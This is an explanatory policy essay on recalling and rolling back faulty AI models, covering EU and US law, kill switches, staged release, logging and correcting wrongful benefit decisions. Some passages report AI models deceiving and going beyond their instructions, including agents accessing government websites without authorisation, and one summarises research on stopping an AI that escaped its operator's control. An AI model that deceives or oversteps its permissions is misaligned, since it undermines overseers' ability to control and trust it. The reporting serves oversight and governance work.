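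The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets designated bodies enforce the AI Act, so a consumer association could sue over a chatbot or credit-scoring model that broke the Act's rules. But the directive protects consumers against traders and would rarely help benefit claimants, pupils or job applicants, who made up most of the victims in the earlier cases. Robodebt's victims could bring a class action because Australian procedure allows one against the government. Some EU countries have broader group actions of their own.

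Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. *Withdrawal* stops further supply of a system, while *recall* means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it there. As with cars, the company has to act first. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

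Article 79 applies when an authority finds the fault. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the national authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority must state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond. By contrast, Anthropic got 90 minutes and no details. For now, authorities can mainly enforce duties already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain practices, because most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

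Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue and make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

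### American proposals and the shut-off debate

On 4 December 2026 three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress or in draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- The revised **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
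- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

None of the three is law. Anthropic supports the general idea, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night it switched the models off, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

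Governments can get some of what they want without an order. During the Fable dispute, the US government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An informal request is quick and easy to reverse, but it leaves customers with no decision to challenge.

A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to build in a way to shut down their systems. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the requirement would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Even if that prediction is wrong, a single switch for a system that hospitals use would be an obvious target for attackers.

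Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, point out that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may shut a system down, what the shutdown covers, and when it is justified. In June the commerce secretary ordered a shutdown. The order covered foreign nationals but cut off everyone, and the letter did not explain why. The bills deal mainly with who may order a shutdown.

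Deciding what an order should switch off is hard, because a company runs its models on many machines and customers build other products on top of them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible switches at every layer of this technology. Switching off one customer's account would cause much less collateral damage than disabling a whole model, but it would be useless if the fault were in the model itself. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may hold a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies even if ordered to.

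*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They might not know where the system was running, and cutting the grid supply might not stop it, since backup generators kept data centres going in two recent events when the grid connection failed. This scenario is far more extreme than a benefits system with a faulty formula, which its owner can usually turn off in an afternoon.

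### Past decisions after a recall

Almost all these powers apply to the system rather than to decisions it has already made. Suppose an EU lender uses an AI model that wrongly refuses 3,000 of the 20,000 people it turns down in a year. A national authority discovers the fault and orders a recall, and the lender stops using the model the same day. The 3,000 wrongful refusals would still stand, and appeals at the rates in the first section's example would correct only 120 of them.

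Vehicle recalls avoid this problem because the manufacturer repairs the dangerous object itself, the car. A decision-making model is more like a factory machine that makes brake parts. If the machine is faulty, the manufacturer has to fix it and also find every car with a bad part. The AI Act's recall provisions cover the model but do not expressly require anyone to look for the faulty decisions it has already made.

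Other rules can partly fill this gap. A data protection authority can order an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data, and a consumer body can seek compensation for the lender's customers. Someone has to bring a separate case for each. Under Ådahl's Swedish proposal, one successful challenge would be enough to start correcting the other errors.

Article 20 of the AI Act will require providers to tell the organisations using a faulty system about the fault. This will help, because those organisations hold the records of the decisions made with it. But they do not have to tell the people they turned down, and they may be unable to find them all. The Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Michigan's automatic fraud findings continued for 22 months, so an agency that kept its logs for only six months would have lost those from the first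 16 months by the time it switched the system off.

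## Designing a rollback policy for a widely used AI model

An agency can keep its logs for longer than the law requires, and a company can decide in advance how it would withdraw a faulty model. A rollback policy that covers both has seven parts, listed here in roughly the order in which people use them:

1. The company releases each new version to a few customers first.
2. It keeps an earlier version that it has tested and can run again.
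3. A log ties each consequential output to the version that produced it.
4. Triggers agreed in advance determine when to investigate and when to stop.
5. A named person makes the decision.
6. The company tells its customers what went wrong and when.
7. The customers reopen the decisions that the fault could have changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic did the first half of this list well enough to withdraw their faulty updates within days or weeks. The last part matters most when a model decides who gets a benefit or a loan.

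### Stopping before release

Holding a model back is less disruptive than withdrawing it later. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

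When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost an upgrade but kept GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). No customer had built anything on the new version, and OpenAI had no customers' decisions to trace.

Cancelling a release does not make a model safe inside the company. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that some of its *agents* (AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks) had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

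### Staged release and flattering tests

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. Most of it would also suit an ordinary software update. The developer freezes the new version, tests it on cases not used to build it, and then gives it a *canary release*, a trial limited to certain users, tasks or permissions. The trial needs a stop condition and somebody with explicit authority to stop it. The version must stay the same throughout the trial so that the developer is monitoring the version it tested.

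The right trial depends on what the system can do. A tool that only summarises documents can be tested on a small share of users. For an agent that changes records, Lonkar suggests having a person approve each action, or running the agent in "shadow mode", where it processes real cases but nobody acts on its output.

Lonkar also simulated the use of a test that scores updates too highly. Each simulated campaign contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, and the acceptance rule required an improvement of at least 0.05. When the test overestimated every update's effect by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15 and passed. A rule that relied on the test results alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A second rule, which first measured the test's bias on separate cases,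 accepted no harmful updates.

The stricter rule that gave this protection also rejected good updates. With 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. The data were synthetic, so the result illustrates the arithmetic of a biased test but doesn't show how often real tests are biased. However, OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings seem to have been biased in this way, making the GPT-4o update look better than it was.

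### An earlier version that still works

Lonkar wants companies to treat rollback as a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. A recovery package would contain the earlier configuration, the versions of the tools it worked with, the settings that direct requests to it, and instructions for converting stored data back. A company could test the package by regularly sending a small share of traffic to the old version.

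A company also has to choose which old version to keep. The previous version may already have a milder form of the fault, as GPT-4o's March version did. Small declines can also add up. If a company lets each update perform up to one percentage point worse than the version before it, the model could be ten points worse after ten updates without breaking the rule. Lonkar therefore also compares every update with a fixed reference version, and requires a separate test before anyone replaces the reference.

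Rollback is much harder when an AI agent carries memories from one session to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works, mostly on such agents. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving memories and only 27 offered any form of rollback, which could mean reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task, or undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest and, in their view, the most important. Even after a stored fact is corrected, the old version can remain in summaries that the agent wrote from it.

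Restoring an agent's memory perfectly can cause harm. Suppose an agent pays a £5,000 invoice on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the company restores the agent's saved state from Monday. The restored memory lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examined systems for saving and restoring agents, identifies mismatches with the outside world and unrecorded external effects as two of five recurring ways rollback goes wrong, and concludes that a correct rollback is not necessarily a secure recovery. The company could prevent the second payment by keeping a list of the agent's external actions, excluding that list from the rollback, and requiring the agent to check it before acting, though this would not recall a sent email or restore a deleted file.

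Customers may have rewritten their prompts and software around the new version, so restoring the old one could break products that were working. Running both versions for a few weeks helps, though it uses more computing power and leaves some people exposed to the fault.

Earlier versions can also have known security flaws. Before restoring one, the company has to add the later security fixes or limit what the model can do. This is easier when the protection is separate from the model, like the classifier Anthropic built for Fable 5, because the company may be able to keep the new protection while restoring the old model.

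A developer cannot roll back weights that people have already downloaded. It can issue a warning and a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Before publishing the weights, a developer therefore has to decide whether it wants to be able to withdraw the model later.

### Why another company's model may be a poor fallback

Competing AI models share many errors, which limits the benefit of switching to a competitor's model when the old version is unusable. On the larger of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, which covered 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to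 over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, averaging all three is about as useful as having 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2).

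*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* suggests that models may fail together partly because some questions are hard for all of them. When its analysis accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and in some cases turned slightly negative. But the result also depended on which models the analysis included. When it included only OpenAI's models, they seemed unrelated, because any question they all failed looked hard.

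For someone choosing a fallback, it matters little whether two models make the same mistakes because they share training data or because some documents are difficult to read. If both models misread a claimant's unusual payslip, the claimant gets a wrong decision from either one.

A rival's model can still be a better backup than another copy of the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by one model were more likely to fail on the same inputs than programs written by different models. The failures overlapped most on difficult inputs, such as values at the limits of what a program had to handle.

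Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to find models that fail differently in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. Compression programs exploit repeated patterns, so two answers that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then repeated the calculation with the characters shuffled, to remove the effect of length and of which characters appeared.

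Pairs of models further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen with this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That reduction is useful, but most of the wrong answers would remain.

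A more direct test is to run the proposed fallback on cases the current model is known to have got wrong. People have to establish the right answers first. Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to overrate weaker models when grading them, because it marks the wrong answers it shares with them as correct.

### What the log has to record

Because several of Claude's faults came from the software and instructions around the model, the log needs more than the model's name. For each consequential output, it should record the model version, its instructions and settings, the documents it received, the output, and what the customer's staff then did. The customer should keep these records for as long as anyone might need to reopen the decision.

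Such a log holds a great deal of private information, often about poor or ill people. Restricting access reduces the risk without removing it.

### Appeals as an alarm

Appeals correct few of the errors from a mass failure, but they can still reveal the failure. Suppose a model screens benefit claims for 40 agencies, each with 500 claims a week. Version 8 goes to four agencies first and to 30 more two weeks later, while the other six stay on version 7. Version 8 misreads payslips from people paid every four weeks as if they were paid every two, which doubles their apparent income.

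In the first two weeks, version 8 decides 4,000 claims and wrongly refuses about 270 people because of the fault. If 5% of them appeal, the agencies receive about 13 extra appeals, or roughly three each, which a manager could easily overlook. If people take about four weeks to appeal, 34 agencies are using version 8 by the time these appeals arrive.

How the supplier groups the appeals now determines whether it notices:

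| How the supplier counts appeals about misread income | Normal fortnight | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All appeals that arrive, from 40 agencies | 30 | 43 |
| Only appeals against version 8's first 4,000 decisions | 3 | 16 |

Only the first increase could be bad luck. Staff can produce the second count only if they record a suspected cause for each appeal and the log shows which model version made each decision.

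A threshold of ten appeals per fortnight would work here. If three is normal and appeals arrive independently, ten or more would arrive by chance in about 0.1% of fortnights. A supplier that checked ten causes every fortnight would get a false alarm about once every three or four years. If the fault is present, the chance of reaching ten appeals is about 96%.

Appeals miss too many errors to be the only way to detect faults, so the agencies should also check decisions at random. If the usual error rate is 3%, a sample of 200 from the first 4,000 decisions would normally contain about six errors, but with this fault it would contain about 19. Staff could have found the fault before the wider release, after 270 wrongful refusals, compared with 4,800 by the end of week six.

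Random checks can also miss errors. If employers near the first four agencies all paid monthly, the trial would include no four-weekly payslips and would not reveal any errors in handling them. The supplier should choose trial agencies whose claimants differ from one another.

### Who can order the rollback

Reaching the threshold should stop any further release and start a full review. Someone then has to decide whether to withdraw the version. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, searched the published safety documents of leading AI developers for the person who makes that decision. They combined these documents and the relevant law into a description of a typical company, then checked who had the power to do what.

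The study found nobody named in the published documents to carry out four important tasks, including pausing, restricting or rerouting a model. One named role could expand a model's use, but no role had the power to reduce it. The study covered agents that developers use internally. Companies may have appointed people without saying so publicly, but a customer still cannot tell from these documents whom to call.

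A rollback policy should name one person and a deputy, give both the power to act without a committee, and ensure that neither person's bonus depends on the release.

### Correcting the decisions of one faulty version

In the invented case, the review starts at the end of week six. By then, version 8 has made 72,000 decisions and turned down 18,000 claims, of which 6,000 involved four-weekly payslips. Staff check 200 of those 6,000 and find 160 wrong, an error rate of 80%. In a sample of the other 12,000 refusals, the rate is the usual 3%.

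The decision-maker sends all new claims to version 7, which is a good fallback because six agencies still use it and staff have confirmed that it reads four-weekly payslips correctly.

Re-running the old decisions is harder because version 8 saved the doubled incomes in people's records. If version 7 used those figures, it would refuse the same people again, so it has to reread the original payslips, which will take three weeks to retrieve. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls such leftover data "data debris", one of six kinds of harm that can outlast a withdrawn system. Others include work routines still built around the system and staff who have lost the skill to manage without it.

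| Version 8's decisions | Number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing payments stopped, four-weekly payslip | 2,000 | Restore all payments now, then re-run |
| New claims refused, four-weekly payslip on file | 3,900 | Re-run, with staff checking any second refusal |
| New claims refused, four-weekly payslip since deleted | 100 | Approve all |
| Other refusals | 12,000 | Leave to ordinary appeals |
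| Approvals | 54,000 | Leave, after a sample check |

The 2,000 people in the first row were living on this money. If the benefit is £100 a week, restoring every payment for three weeks gives £480,000 to 1,600 people who are entitled to it and £120,000 to 400 who are not. The agencies should not try to recover the £120,000, because that would make poor households pay for the supplier's mistake.

The 3,900 new claimants can wait a little longer, since most of them have not lost an income they already had. About 780 will probably be refused again, few enough for staff to read each file. The 100 claims with deleted payslips cannot be re-run. At an error rate of 80%, approving them all does less harm than rejecting them all, by the break-even condition in the first section, and only about 20 would be approved wrongly.

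Re-running the other 12,000 refusals would create new errors, because the two versions disagree on some cases for reasons unrelated to the fault. If the agencies accepted every approval from the second run, claimants would get the better of two results, much as English pupils did in 2020.

On the day it withdraws version 8, the supplier should notify the 34 agencies that used it and send each a list of the affected decisions. It should tell the other six not to install it and to check any income figures they received from elsewhere. The agencies should tell the 6,000 claimants that they do not have to appeal and that the appeal deadline no longer applies to them. They should also correct the records held by anyone they shared the decisions with, such as a housing office. Some letters will come back undelivered, so no agency should treat silence as agreement.

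A fixed payment would be a quick way to cover later losses, such as late fees and borrowing costs, because the log already records who went without money and for how many weeks.

### Abuse, lost service and concealment

A competitor or campaign group could try to force a rollback by organising appeals. In this design, ten appeals only start a review, and the organisers cannot choose which files staff will sample, though they could still waste some staff time. A company could also abuse the policy by citing a trigger to retire a model that had become expensive to run. That would be harder if the company had to publish the sample results and restore the model if the results showed nothing wrong.

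The next objection is that a rollback also removes the new version's improvements. Suppose version 8's error rate was one percentage point lower than version 7's on everything except four-weekly payslips. Across 34 agencies, that would mean at most 170 fewer errors a week, while the fault causes about 1,130. Rolling back is clearly right in this case. Keeping version 8 and sending only the four-weekly payslips to staff would be better still, but version 8 cannot identify those payslips itself, because its fault is that it misreads the pay period.

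Concealment is the hardest problem, because a company has a reason not to look for faults if finding one leads to an expensive rollback. Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing AI systems, which includes freezing the decision logs, keeping an appeals channel open and naming an officer to take responsibility for any remaining harm. He concedes that organisations following it would produce the evidence most likely to be used against them.

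One of his two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it marked down women's applications. Amazon never published a review, so nobody outside the company knows whether the tool's scores changed how recruiters judged people afterwards.

Research on what organisations do after failures is limited by the same lack of information. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 entries in three AI incident databases, with one news article representing each entry. They classified 6,893 of the entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover all the responses, so they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. In each database, between 77% and 81% of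 the classified entries included at least one of the new categories.

That figure combines companies that withdrew a product with companies that denied having a problem, so it cannot show how common rollbacks are. The study also does not check whether organisations did what they announced, or whether those actions helped. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial prolongs harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need. This is plausible and consistent with Robodebt, but their data do not measure the delay.

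Frimpong doubts that companies will adopt his protocol voluntarily, because the first to document its failures honestly would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. He wants large customers and regulators to require it, with some legal protection for organisations that report in good faith, as in aviation. The 40 agencies could do much of this by contract. They could hold the logs and count the appeals themselves, so that they would not depend on the supplier to find faults.

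Legal protection needs limits, or a company could escape responsibility by reporting its own fault. One reasonable rule would exempt a supplier from fines for a fault it reported promptly, but still make it pay to correct the decisions. Each extra week that version 8 stays in use adds about 1,130 wrongful refusals to correct, so the supplier would save money by reporting early.
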